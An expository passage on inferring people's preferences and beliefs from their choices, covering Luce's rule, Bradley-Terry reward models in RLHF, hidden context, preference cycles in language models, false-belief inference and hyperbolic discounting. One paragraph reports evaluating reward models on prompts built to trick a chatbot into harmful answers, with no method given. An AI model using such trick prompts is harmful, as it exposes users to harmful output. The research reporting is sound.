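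In Bossert and Suzumura's more practical approach, the observer lists the options that the norm forbids a person to take from particular menus, removes those options, and applies modified axioms to what is left. With "never take the last slice" on the list, Maya's choices pass. She would still fail if, for example, she took no cake from a plate of three slices but took a slice from a plate of two. However, the method allows any list, so an observer who writes the list after seeing the choices can excuse any choices.

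The best safeguard for someone trying to predict behaviour is to test the redescription on new choices. "Maya does not take the last one" predicts what she will do with the last biscuit and the last seat on a bench, but "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" predicts nothing about any other pair of shares. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2015) builds a framework on this idea, explaining choices by the properties that matter to a person, including properties of the situation. It also describes a guest who, out of politeness, always takes the second-largest piece of cake. The guest violates the weak axiom, yet an observer who has spotted the pattern can predict their choice from any plate.

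An observer can also ask people whether their contradictory choices were mistakes. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes a method by Nielsen and Rehbeck, who explained axioms to people in abstract terms and asked whether they endorsed them. They then showed people where their own choices between lotteries had broken the axioms, and let them revise either the choices or the endorsement. Someone who changes the choice is treating it as a mistake, while someone who withdraws the endorsement is standing by the choice. Explaining the axioms may itself influence the answers.

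### The red bus and the blue bus

Real choices are partly random, so an assistant will usually see proportions. It might see Maya take coffee over tea on 70 mornings out of 100, and the 30 exceptions contradict nothing if her choices are noisy. Boltzmann-rational choice keeps the odds between two options the same whatever else is available. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed this as a consistency condition for noisy choice in general, and economists call it *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. If it holds, each option has a fixed positive weight v, and a person picks it with probability

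$$P(a \mid A)=\frac{v(a)}{\sum_{b\in A} v(b)}$$

where A is the set of available options. Boltzmann-rational choice is the special case in which v is exp(β × value).

The condition fails for near-duplicates, such as the two ways of turning right in the corridor. In the standard example, Maya is indifferent between driving to work and taking a red bus, and does each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. Under Luce's axiom, the odds of car to red bus must stay at one to one. Since the blue bus is as good as the red, each of the three options gets a third, and Maya's chance of driving falls from 1/2 to 1/3. In reality, she would presumably still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time.

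The error also affects what an observer infers. An assistant that sees Maya drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time will give the car twice the weight of either bus. Under the Boltzmann rule, it will infer that the car is worth ln 2/β more to her than either bus, or 0.69 at β = 1, though she has no such preference. If the company withdraws the blue bus, the assistant will expect her to drive two days in three, but she will still drive only half the time.

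One remedy is to model the choice in two stages, first between car and bus, then between the bus colours. But the assistant must already know that the colour doesn't matter to Maya. Whether two buses count as one option or two depends on what she cares about, as it did with Maurice's evenings at home.

### How a cycle becomes three equal scores

The same choice rule is used to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a *reward model* that gives each answer a score. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The usual reward model is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which is Luce's rule for two options:

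$$P(a \text{ beats } b)=\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}}$$

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that this model cannot represent a cycle. If A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C.

Suppose people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one. To fit the scores, developers maximise the probability of the observed comparisons. Setting the derivative with respect to each score to zero gives a simple condition when every pair appears equally often:

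$$\sum_{b\neq a} P_{\text{observed}}(a \text{ beats } b)=\sum_{b\neq a} P_{\text{model}}(a \text{ beats } b)$$

Each answer's predicted wins must add up to its actual wins. A beats B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3, for a total of 1, and the totals for B and C are also 1. Equal scores meet this condition because they predict 1/2 + 1/2 for every answer, and no unequal scores do. The fitted model therefore predicts that people are equally likely to choose either answer in any pair.

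With enough data, a fair coin is a poor explanation for cyclic choices. If people compare each pair 90 times and choose A over B, B over C, and C over A 60 times each, a model that gives each of those choices a probability of two-thirds makes the results more than four million times as probable as the coin does. But the Bradley-Terry model can't represent a cycle, so it can only fit the pattern as noise.

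*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* describes an alternative from 2025, the General Preference Model, which scores pairs of answers instead of individual answers. Swapping the two answers reverses the sign of the score, and the scores around a loop need not sum to zero. All three pairs in the example can have a score of ln 2, which reproduces the two-to-one odds exactly.

A system that can represent a cycle still needs a way to choose an answer, because none of the three is best. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes an approach by Munos and colleagues that treats training as a game between two players, each trying to produce the answer people prefer. In the symmetric cycle, the best strategy is to give each answer a third of the time, as in rock, paper, scissors. A system that scores the three answers equally also has no reason to favour any of them, so misreading the cycle as indifference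 may do little harm to its behaviour in this case. It does more harm to the developers' understanding, because they will conclude that people don't care which answer they get.

### Hidden context

The two-to-one cycle can come from three people who never contradict themselves. If one ranks the answers A > B > C, another B > C > A, and the third C > A > B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The contradiction appears only when somebody pools their choices without recording who made them.

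Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is not given to the reward model as input. It may be the identity of the person choosing, the day of the week, the instructions they were following, or a passing error of judgement. Because some of these change from one choice to the next, a single person's choices can contradict one another in the same way as choices collected from many people.

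A Bradley-Terry model fitted to contradictory choices provably ranks options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. Fitting the model makes each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Predicted wins rise with an option's score, so an option with more actual wins must get a higher score. The proof assumes that every pair appears equally often and that the model can assign any scores.

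Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Some students need to hear about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for people on low incomes, and the others find the information a slight nuisance. Suppose that 80 per cent of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of value when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20 per cent gain 10. Mentioning it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units per user on average. But four comparisons in five favour the answer that leaves it out, so the fitted model scores that answer higher by ln 4, or 1.39, and training makes the chatbot stop mentioning the grant.

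More comparisons would not help, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. The data would be identical if the grant were worth 10,000 units to the students who need it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method limited to such comparisons can always rank answers correctly by average value.

With three or more options, the fitted scores can contradict the majority of choices too. Suppose Maya has work on 60 per cent of mornings, and on those mornings she ranks coffee above tea above juice. On the other 40 per cent she ranks tea above juice above coffee. The assistant records her choices between pairs of drinks but not whether she is working.

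| | Beats coffee | Beats tea | Beats juice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Tea | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Juice | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

Coffee beats each of the other drinks on most mornings, but tea has the highest average and gets the highest score. The fitted model predicts that Maya will choose tea over coffee 58 per cent of the time, but she does so 40 per cent of the time. If the assistant had never offered juice, it would have ranked coffee first. An assistant that knew whether she was working could bring the right drink every morning.

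Pairwise choices may not reveal which groups exist. If half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, or if everyone chooses by tossing a coin. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices cannot identify the hidden types of annotator and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. In this example, one full ranking from each person would be enough, because everyone in the first population puts B in the middle and everyone in the second puts A there.

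A reward model can at least detect that it is missing information. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted a range of possible scores to each answer instead of a single number. They used a public dataset in which people had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, and they did not tell the model which was which. In one version of their method, the answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the two combined.

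They then tested prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one 25 per cent of the time. Ranking answers by the bottom of their range of scores reduced this to 20 per cent in one version and 13 per cent in another. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from about 68 to 66 per cent.

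### When the contradictory chooser is a language model

Language models are also increasingly used to compare options. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, cite a finding by Xu and colleagues that when language models judge other models' answers, cycles in their judgments make the final ranking depend on which model serves as the baseline. Chawla and colleagues tested the assumption, made by most researchers, that such cycles are noise around a single ranking. They had seven models with downloadable weights compare 50 items in pairs on each of four tasks, about jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and whom a runaway car should kill.

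The researchers tested a rule that choices must follow if they come from a single ranking with independent noise. If A beats B 70 per cent of the time and B beats C 60 per cent of the time, A must beat C at least 70 per cent of the time. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule significantly more than noise would explain, even with the wording and the order of the options fixed. In the car dilemmas, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

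Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores. On pairs left out of the fitting, the mixture predicted choices at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the half-lives and the car dilemmas. They also fitted it to human answers to the car dilemmas and found disagreement that a single average ranking would have hidden. One ranking, with 59 per cent of the weight, favoured children and pregnant women. Another, with 26 per cent, favoured doctors, executives and other law-abiding people of high status, and the remaining 15 per cent went to a ranking unlike the first.

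Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that a single ranking whose errors are correlated across comparisons could produce similar data, so the better predictions do not prove that a language model contains several sets of values. They also had no independent check on the rankings they found. Their method was less reliable in simulations with five true rankings, which casts doubt on the 4.9 effective rankings they report for DeepSeek-R1 14B in the car dilemmas.

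Several models also needed a mixture of rankings on the factual tasks, which is another reason for caution. Denver is the nineteenth-largest city in the United States, but two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B put it third, and the ranking with the most weight put it forty-first. Triples of cities that included Denver broke the rule 13.8 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 5.7 per cent. The model was confused about Denver, but its choices had the same statistical form as a conflict between values. Chawla and colleagues could interpret them as confusion because they knew that the question had a right answer.

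## How can an observer tell a false belief from a different goal?

An assistant may know something about the world that the person it is watching does not, just as the researchers knew Denver's real rank. But it can use this knowledge only if its model of the person's behaviour allows for the person having false beliefs.

Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who goes to a café that has already closed. An observer that assumes the person knew it was closed needs another reason for the trip, so it may infer that they like walking and did not want a drink. Steinhardt and Evans also imagine a program that infers goals from key-presses on a laptop. If the owner keeps forgetting passwords and resetting them, the program might conclude that the owner wants to reset passwords. An observer can also underestimate what someone knows, and then a good plan may look foolish.

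### Inferring goals and beliefs together

As with Maya and her mug, each hypothesis has to pair a goal with a belief. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) writes out the inference for beliefs that change over time. If the observer knows the true state s and the person's belief b stays fixed, it simplifies to

$$P(g,b\mid a_{1:T},s)\;\propto\;P(g)\,P(b\mid s)\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(a_t\mid b,g)$$

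where g is the goal and the a's are the actions.

Suppose Maya takes the road to a café that has closed early today. The assistant has read the closure notice online and assigns a probability of 0.5 that she has read it too. Its prior probabilities are 0.8 that she wants coffee and 0.2 that she wants a walk.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of taking this road | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants coffee, thinks the café is open | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.818 |
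| Wants coffee, knows it is closed | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Wants a walk | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.136 |

The assistant gives a probability of 0.86 that Maya wants coffee. If it had assumed that she knew about the closure, it would have given a walk 0.60. With even a 5 per cent chance that she missed the notice, coffee would still be the most likely goal, at 0.55. Someone expecting coffee would walk past the café without trying the door perhaps one time in twenty, and anyone else would nearly always do so. If Maya walks past without trying it, a walk becomes the best guess, at 0.61.

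*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* assumes that the agent knows its environment perfectly, which lets an observer learn about hidden parts of the world from the agent's actions. By that reasoning, Maya's confident walk would be evidence that the café had reopened. An assistant should take this possibility seriously when its information is old.

### Why one choice cannot separate beliefs from values

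The café example was easy because the assistant had definite ideas about what coffee was worth to Maya. Suppose it has none. Staying at home is worth 1 to her, a closed café is worth nothing, and an open one is worth some unknown amount. She may think there is a 0.2 chance that the café is open and value the coffee at 10, or think there is a 0.8 chance and value it at 2.5. The expected value of going is 2 either way. Both descriptions therefore predict that she goes on 73 per cent of mornings at β = 1, and the two predictions are also equal at every other β. Even a thousand such mornings would not change the assistant's odds between them.

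The difference between a false belief and a different goal matters once the assistant can act on it. Suppose it could drive her to a café that is certainly open, at a cost to her of 5. She should accept if the coffee is worth 10 to her and refuse if it is worth 2.5.

The assistant can separate the two descriptions by watching Maya on days when it knows what she believes. Suppose the café sometimes hangs out a sign that she can see from her window, saying "open" or "closed". Let L be the logarithm of her odds of going. With v for the value of the coffee and p for her belief on days without a sign, L is β(v − 1) when the sign says open, −β when it says closed, and β(pv − 1) when there is no sign. Therefore

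$$p=\frac{L_{\text{no sign}}-L_{\text{closed}}}{L_{\text{open}}-L_{\text{closed}}}$$

and β cancels. At β = 1, L is 1 without a sign and −1 when the café is closed. If she goes on 82 per cent of "open" days, L there is 1.5 and p is 2/2.5 = 0.8. If she goes almost without fail, L is 9 and p is 0.2. The calculation requires the coffee to be worth the same to her on all three kinds of day. It would go wrong if the café put the sign out only in sunshine and Maya liked coffee more in the sun.

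Her efforts to find out whether the café is open are informative too. If she could phone first, she would stay at home whenever it was closed. Avoiding those wasted trips adds (1 − p) × 1 to her expected value, which is 0.8 for the doubtful Maya and 0.2 for the confident one. If the bother of phoning subtracts 0.5, only the doubtful Maya has reason to call.

Both tests assume that staying at home is worth 1 whether or not the café is open. Economists call such values *state-independent*. According to *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023), it is well known that ordinary choices cannot reveal beliefs without this assumption. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives the example of a woman whose husband is ill. Her bets on his recovery would be a poor guide to her beliefs, because money may be worth more or less to her if he does not recover.

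Tsakas's solution is to have her bet on something else, such as whether a coin toss assigned the husband to a drug or a placebo. She makes one bet that counts only if he recovers and another that counts only if he doesn't. Within each bet, his health is the same whether she wins or loses, so the special value money has for her in that state cancels out.

Say her bets imply a 0.4 chance that he had the placebo if he recovers, and 0.6 if he does not. The overall chance of a placebo is 0.5, so the probability x she gives his recovery must satisfy 0.4x + 0.6(1 − x) = 0.5, which gives x = 0.5. By Bayes' rule, she gives him a 0.4 chance of recovering on the placebo, and since a placebo does nothing, that is also her belief about his recovery without the trial. The method would fail if she thought the drug was useless, because both bets would then imply 0.5 and any value of x would fit.

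### Learning what someone thinks the controls do

People can be wrong about what their actions do, as well as about facts such as whether a café is open. Suppose Maya comes in cold and turns the thermostat to 28 degrees because she thinks a higher setting heats the room faster. An assistant that assumes she understands thermostats will infer that she wants the room at 28. If it knew about her mistake, it could heat the room to 21 and stop.

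Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a method for such cases. It begins with tasks whose goals the assistant already knows, and looks for the beliefs that would make the person's actions most probable. The behavioural model is Boltzmann-rational choice, but it calculates the value of an action from what the person expects to happen:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

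T(s′ | s, a) is the probability the person assigns to reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. Reddy and colleagues call T the person's *internal dynamics*. R is the reward, V(s′) is the value of being in s′, and γ discounts later rewards. Ordinary IRL sets T to the real dynamics and searches for R, whereas this method takes R as known and searches for T. It cannot learn T by recording what followed each action, because the person may have expected something else. It therefore adjusts T and Q together to fit the person's actions, with a penalty for any departure from the equation.

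When there is only one known task and its target never changes, an observer can explain any button presses with a useless T, in which the person believes that every button leads straight to the target. Demonstrations on several tasks rule this out, because the same beliefs have to explain attempts to reach different targets. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting T to outcomes that some real action could produce, so that the person could be wrong about which button does what but not about what is possible.

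The assistant then uses T on tasks whose goals it doesn't know. When the person presses a button, T gives the state they expected to reach next, and the assistant carries out the real action whose result is closest to that state. The assistant never needs to work out the final goal. The method assumes that the person's beliefs stay the same, that they plan nearly optimally given those beliefs, and that the assistant knows the real dynamics.

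The first tests used simulated people. In one, described in the appendix to *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, a user moved around a grid of 49 squares with four buttons whose labels were scrambled. The algorithm had 1,000 attempts at each target to learn from. It recovered the user's beliefs accurately when the scramble was the same everywhere, and accuracy rose with the number of targets. It did much worse when the scramble varied from square to square. In another test, the user kept overshooting because it steered a moving point as though inertia did not exist, and the algorithm correctly inferred this assumption.

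Reddy and colleagues also used the scrambled grid to infer rewards. A standard IRL algorithm failed under the assumption that the user knew what the buttons did, and succeeded when given the beliefs estimated from earlier tasks. They also adapted a method from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) to estimate the user's rewards and beliefs at the same time. This did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

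Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to bring a spacecraft down between two flags. Each played 45 rounds with the assistant translating their actions and 45 without, in varying order. Unaided players crashed often, as though they underestimated gravity, and the physics of a slower version of the game best explained their actions. With the assistant, they landed significantly more often, crashed less, and went from 18 actions a minute to 84. On a seven-point scale, agreement with "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Agreement with "I understood how to complete the task" was already 6.42 without help, so the players' problem was with the controls and not the goal.

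The study is better evidence that the assistance helped than that the inferred beliefs were right. Reddy and colleagues did not independently measure the players' beliefs, and treated the improvement as a reason to trust their estimate. But the assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, and they did not compare it with an assistant that only slowed the game down. Players who understood gravity perfectly but reacted slowly might have crashed in the same way. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort.

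*Assisted Perception* (2020) corrects the person's beliefs instead of their actions. Its assistant learns how a user forms beliefs from what they see, then alters the display to bring the user's belief as close as possible to its own. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) returns to estimating rewards and beliefs together, and explains why this needs extra constraints. A person might choose an action because they value its outcome highly or because they overestimate the chance of that outcome, and without the constraints the algorithm cannot distinguish the two. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) measures the effect of ignoring false beliefs, using simulated people who underestimated how often their moves would go wrong. The error in the inferred reward was small when the false belief barely changed their behaviour,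 and grew as their behaviour changed more.

### What the observer has to know already

Economists have worked on the same problem under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys that literature alongside IRL, and collects results from the 1990s onwards showing that a policy does not fix a person's rewards and beliefs uniquely. With three states and two actions, a policy consists of three independent probabilities, while the rewards, beliefs and discount factor behind it contain 22 numbers by Rawat and Rust's count. Some of the 22 are redundant because probabilities add up to one, but there are still far too many for the policy to determine. A perfect fit to someone's behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what they want or believe. For example, setting each action's reward to the logarithm of how often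 the person chooses it always reproduces their behaviour exactly, whatever they want.

The observer needs information beyond the person's actions, and one option is to know the reward. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server earns 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. By also restricting the form the beliefs could take, they could infer what servers believed about where to aim, and they attribute the players' suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a more general theorem for AI agents. If an observer knows an agent's utility and sees the agent respond almost optimally to many small changes in its environment, those responses determine an approximate causal model of everything in the environment that affects the utility. But only an agent with nearly correct beliefs could respond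 that well, so the theorem is little help with someone who is badly mistaken.

The other common option is to assume *rational expectations*, which means that the probabilities people have in mind match the real ones. The observer can then estimate people's beliefs from records of what happened. To recover the rewards as well, it must know the discount factor and the reward of one action in each state, or make some equally strong assumption. Under rational expectations, Maya can still be unlucky and find the café closed one day. But if she goes every Sunday and it is always closed on Sundays, the observer must conclude that she likes the walk. Rawat and Rust warn that newer "model-free" IRL methods, which learn directly from recorded transitions without estimating the dynamics, make this assumption implicitly.

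Watching someone in more than one environment also helps. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that an observer can identify an agent's rewards up to a constant from its behavior in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics, provided the agent plans with the true dynamics in both.

Sometimes an observer can identify beliefs and rewards together without assuming that all the beliefs are correct. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes how Aguirregabiria and Magesan did this for rival firms. They needed a variable that affects what a firm expects its rival to do but not the firm's own payoff, and reliable estimates of the firm's beliefs at two values of that variable. Maya's café sign works in much the same way, with "open" and "closed" as the two known points. Aguirregabiria and Magesan applied the method to McDonald's and Burger King's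 decisions about how many restaurants to run in the UK, and found significant evidence that Burger King's beliefs were biased. Assuming unbiased beliefs would have made competition between the chains look much less important than it was.

The observer must justify each of these assumptions with something other than the behaviour it is trying to explain, because behaviour alone generally cannot distinguish a false belief from a different goal.

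### When a request rests on a false belief

An assistant that takes instructions in words faces the same problem, because a request is also an action based on what the person believes. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who gets an error because the programming language Python cannot find a package. The programmer concludes that the package is missing and asks an AI agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so reinstalling the package will not fix the error.

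BASIS is a benchmark of 390 such cases about software, education, culture and personal preferences. Ruan and colleagues took real tasks from existing datasets and used a language model to generate a plausible false belief, the observation that led to it, a request and ten turns of conversation. The model under test has to infer the user's belief and relevant background and propose a solution. The researchers prompted it for each of these separately in one setting, and in another prompted it to infer the belief and background first and use them in its solution. A second language model graded the answers against a checklist, and its grades for solutions matched human grades 83 per cent of the time in a sample of 300 cases.

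The scores below are averages over the four subjects, out of 100.

| Model | Belief, asked separately | Solution, asked separately | Solution, after inferring the belief | The same, with ten turns of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 | 24 | 37 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46 | 33 | 38 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56 | 42 | 48 | 62 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 45 | 20 | 31 | 62 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 14 | 16 | 42 |
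| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 26 | 5 | 11 | 28 |

Asking a model to consider the user's belief improved its solutions on average, beyond any gain from asking it to think. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 26 when told to reason step by step and 37 when told to consider the user's beliefs and background. Giving models the user's actual belief and background generally helped, while giving them a different user's made their solutions worse.

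The low scores without conversation are harder to interpret, because a single error message may not contain enough evidence to find the real cause, in which case no model could do well. Conversation raised scores considerably, but Ruan and colleagues did not test separate requests with ten turns of history, so the last column does not show how much of the gain came from considering the user's beliefs. They also left out the strongest models available that autumn.

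The most revealing failure is "premise-blind repair", in which a model accepts the user's mistaken belief and tries to make their plan work. In one case, a cook tries to make hot-pot stock by dissolving sesame paste in boiling water, but the paste is meant for a dipping sauce. InternLM, a smaller model, suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to help it mix. GPT-5 told the cook that the paste was not a soup base.

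A model can also correctly identify what a person believes and still be misled by it. In one case, a developer blamed a failed database connection on how a program read the file paths of its security certificates. Qwen3-8B identified this belief, then gave the same diagnosis. The real fault was that the program never passed on the certificate settings. After further training on BASIS-style cases, the same model found the fault. Ruan and colleagues chose this example for its clear contrast, but the training also raised average solution scores in ten-turn conversations from 32 to 41.

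They also examined 100 real conversations between programmers and coding agents. In 47, the programmer's instructions were incomplete or incorrect, and following them literally could not have finished the job. The agents followed them literally in 22 of these cases and found and fixed the underlying problem in only 9. In the other 16, they asked for clarification but accepted the programmer's mistaken framing, as an agent would by asking which version of the package to reinstall. These figures probably overstate how often programmers are mistaken. The sample included only conversations of more than eight turns, which are more likely to involve trouble, and 24 of the 47 instructions were incomplete but contained nothing false.

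## How can short-sightedness and failed plans be told apart from preference?

People also act against their own goals even when they know all the facts. Suppose Maya can spend her eating-out money on a takeaway tonight, worth 10 to her, or on a restaurant meal in three days, worth 15. Ten days ago she planned on the restaurant, but tonight she orders the takeaway. Her tastes and information haven't changed. An assistant would infer from her plan that she prefers the restaurant, but from tonight's order that she prefers the takeaway.

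### Preferences that reverse as the moment approaches

A single reward function can explain both choices if Maya discounts the future in a particular way. *Hyperbolic discounting* divides the value of a reward by one plus a constant times the delay:

$$V=\frac{R}{1+kD}$$

R is the value of the reward when it arrives, D is the delay, and k sets how steeply value falls with delay. With k = 1 per day, the takeaway is worth 10 to her tonight and the restaurant is worth 15/4, or 3.75. Ten days ago, the meals were ten and thirteen days away, so they were worth 10/11 and 15/14, or about 0.91 and 1.07. The takeaway becomes worth more than the restaurant once the takeaway is less than five days away.

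Most IRL algorithms assume *exponential discounting*, which multiplies value by the same factor γ for each day of delay. The restaurant is then worth 1.5γ³ times as much as the takeaway, however far off the two meals are, so the preference between them never reverses. Under this assumption, anyone who prefers 10 now to 15 next week must also prefer 10 in 25 weeks to 15 in 26 (Crawford, 2012, *Behavioural Economics*). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a 1955 proof that only exponential discounting rules out such reversals, along with extensive evidence that hyperbolic discounting describes people better.

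In one example, joining a gym has a value of −1, exercising −16, and the benefit afterwards 30. A person who discounts hyperbolically divides each value by 1 + kt, where t is the number of steps until it arrives. With k = 1 and one step between events, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person joins. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. An observer who assumed exponential discounting might infer that they value membership itself. Skalse and Abate prove that even complete knowledge of such a person's behaviour generally does not determine which policy would serve their reward function best.

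### The doughnut shop on the way to the café

Agents whose preferences reverse can be *naive* or *sophisticated*. A naive agent expects its future self to weigh the options as it does today, while a sophisticated agent correctly predicts that its future self will be tempted. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) illustrates the difference with two people looking for lunch. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café and goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Beth, who is sophisticated and has similar tastes, takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

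Alice's walk was a poor way to reach either goal, because another branch of the doughnut chain was nearer to where she started. Suppose that a doughnut is worth 10 and a meal at the café 20, with k = 1 per step. The nearer doughnut shop is 10 steps away, the second is 11, and the café is 3 steps past the second. At the start, the café is worth 20/15, or 1.33, against 0.91 for the nearer doughnut, so Alice sets off for the café. At the door of the second shop, the doughnut is worth 10 and the café 5, so she buys the doughnut. Beth knows this would happen to her too, so she will accept a detour of up to six steps to avoid the shop. If the only detour is longer, she will go straight to the nearer doughnut.

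An observer who knows k and the value of a doughnut can use Alice's walk to put bounds on how much she values the café. It must be worth more than 13.6 to her, or she would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop, and less than 40, or she would have walked past the second one. An observer who allows only for random noise has to treat the same walk as a series of errors.

Evans and colleagues built a model that infers a person's rewards, beliefs, noise level and type of discounting together, and compared its inferences with people's. In the first experiment, 120 participants had already seen the person go to the café twice. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding it as the best explanation of Beth's. In the second, 71 participants saw one of the routes without any history and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned temptation less often than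 false beliefs, such as not knowing about the nearer branch, or a simple preference for one shop. The model ranked the explanations similarly, because temptation produces these routes only for a narrow range of values.

In the third experiment, 50 participants saw the same person choose doughnuts twice and the café once, by Beth's roundabout route. Counting choices would favour doughnuts, but 54 per cent of participants thought the person preferred the café, and the model gave this a probability of 0.59. The margin of error on the 54 per cent was 7 points, so participants may have been evenly split, but even then many of them were not simply counting choices. Neither answer can be checked, because the animated characters had no real preferences. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs a better standard than human judgement.

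*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) models people as a mixture of an impulsive and a deliberate decision-maker. An algorithm that assumed a single rational decision-maker could infer the wrong goals for them and recommend changes that left them worse off. For example, an assistant that ignored temptation might infer from Alice's lunch that she wants doughnuts and start directing her to the nearest one.

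### Nine days of putting it off

Steinhardt and Evans describe a longer case of the same problem. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working on it lowers her utility by 1, and finishing earns her an unknown reward R, minus a small penalty that grows each day. She relaxes for eight days and does the task on the ninth. The observer watches her each day and estimates R.

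The first model assumed that Alice was optimal apart from an unknown amount of Boltzmann noise. An optimal person would do the task on the first day or never, because waiting gains nothing. After six days of relaxing, this model gave a very high probability that R was less than 1, meaning that Alice did not care enough about the task to do it. When she finished it on the ninth day, the estimate of R jumped back to just above its prior average.

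A small version of the calculation shows why. Suppose R is either 3 or 0, Alice either follows her interests closely (β = 10) or acts at random (β = 0), and all four combinations are equally likely beforehand. The daily penalty is 0.1.

| Hypothesis | Probability of relaxing for six days | Probability of relaxing for eight days, then working |
|---|---|---|
| Cares, purposeful | 0.0004 | 0.00003 |
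| Does not care, purposeful | 0.9999 | 0.00000002 |
| Cares, at random | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| Does not care, at random | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| **Posterior probability that she cares** | **0.016** | **0.50** |

If Alice acts purposefully, the eight days of relaxing are evidence that she doesn't care, but the ninth day is evidence that she does. The remaining explanation is that she acts randomly, in which case her actions aren't evidence for either value of R.

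The observer can do worse than return to its prior. If it also considers a moderate β of 2, it can explain the ninth day as a single slip by somebody who does not care. The probability that she cares is then only 0.17, even though she has just done the work.

Steinhardt and Evans also tried a model in which Alice might be a hyperbolic discounter, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring. Suppose the reward R is 2.6 and arrives a day after the work, with k = 1 and no penalty for lateness. Working today is worth −1 + 2.6/2 = 0.30 to her, and working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.6/3 = 0.37, so she puts it off. She makes the same calculation each day until the ninth, when she can no longer put it off and works because 0.30 is better than nothing. For a naive discounter of this kind, relaxing for eight days and then working implies that R is between 2 and 3.

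A sophisticated Alice with the same reward would finish on day 3. She would know that if she waited, she would not do the work until day 6, which is worth only 0.27 to her on day 3. An observer can use this difference to tell which kind of procrastinator she is. *Revealing Sophistication and Naïveté from Procrastination* (Freeman, 2016) proves that an extra opportunity to do a task can make a naive person finish later but not earlier, and a sophisticated person finish earlier but not later. If Alice gets a tenth day, a naive Alice uses it, while a sophisticated Alice finishes on day 1.

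### Waiting for an easier day

Finishing at the last minute does not prove that someone is short-sighted. In the examples so far, the work was equally unpleasant every day, but if some days are easier than others, a perfectly patient person may wait for an easy day and accept a harder one only when the deadline is close.

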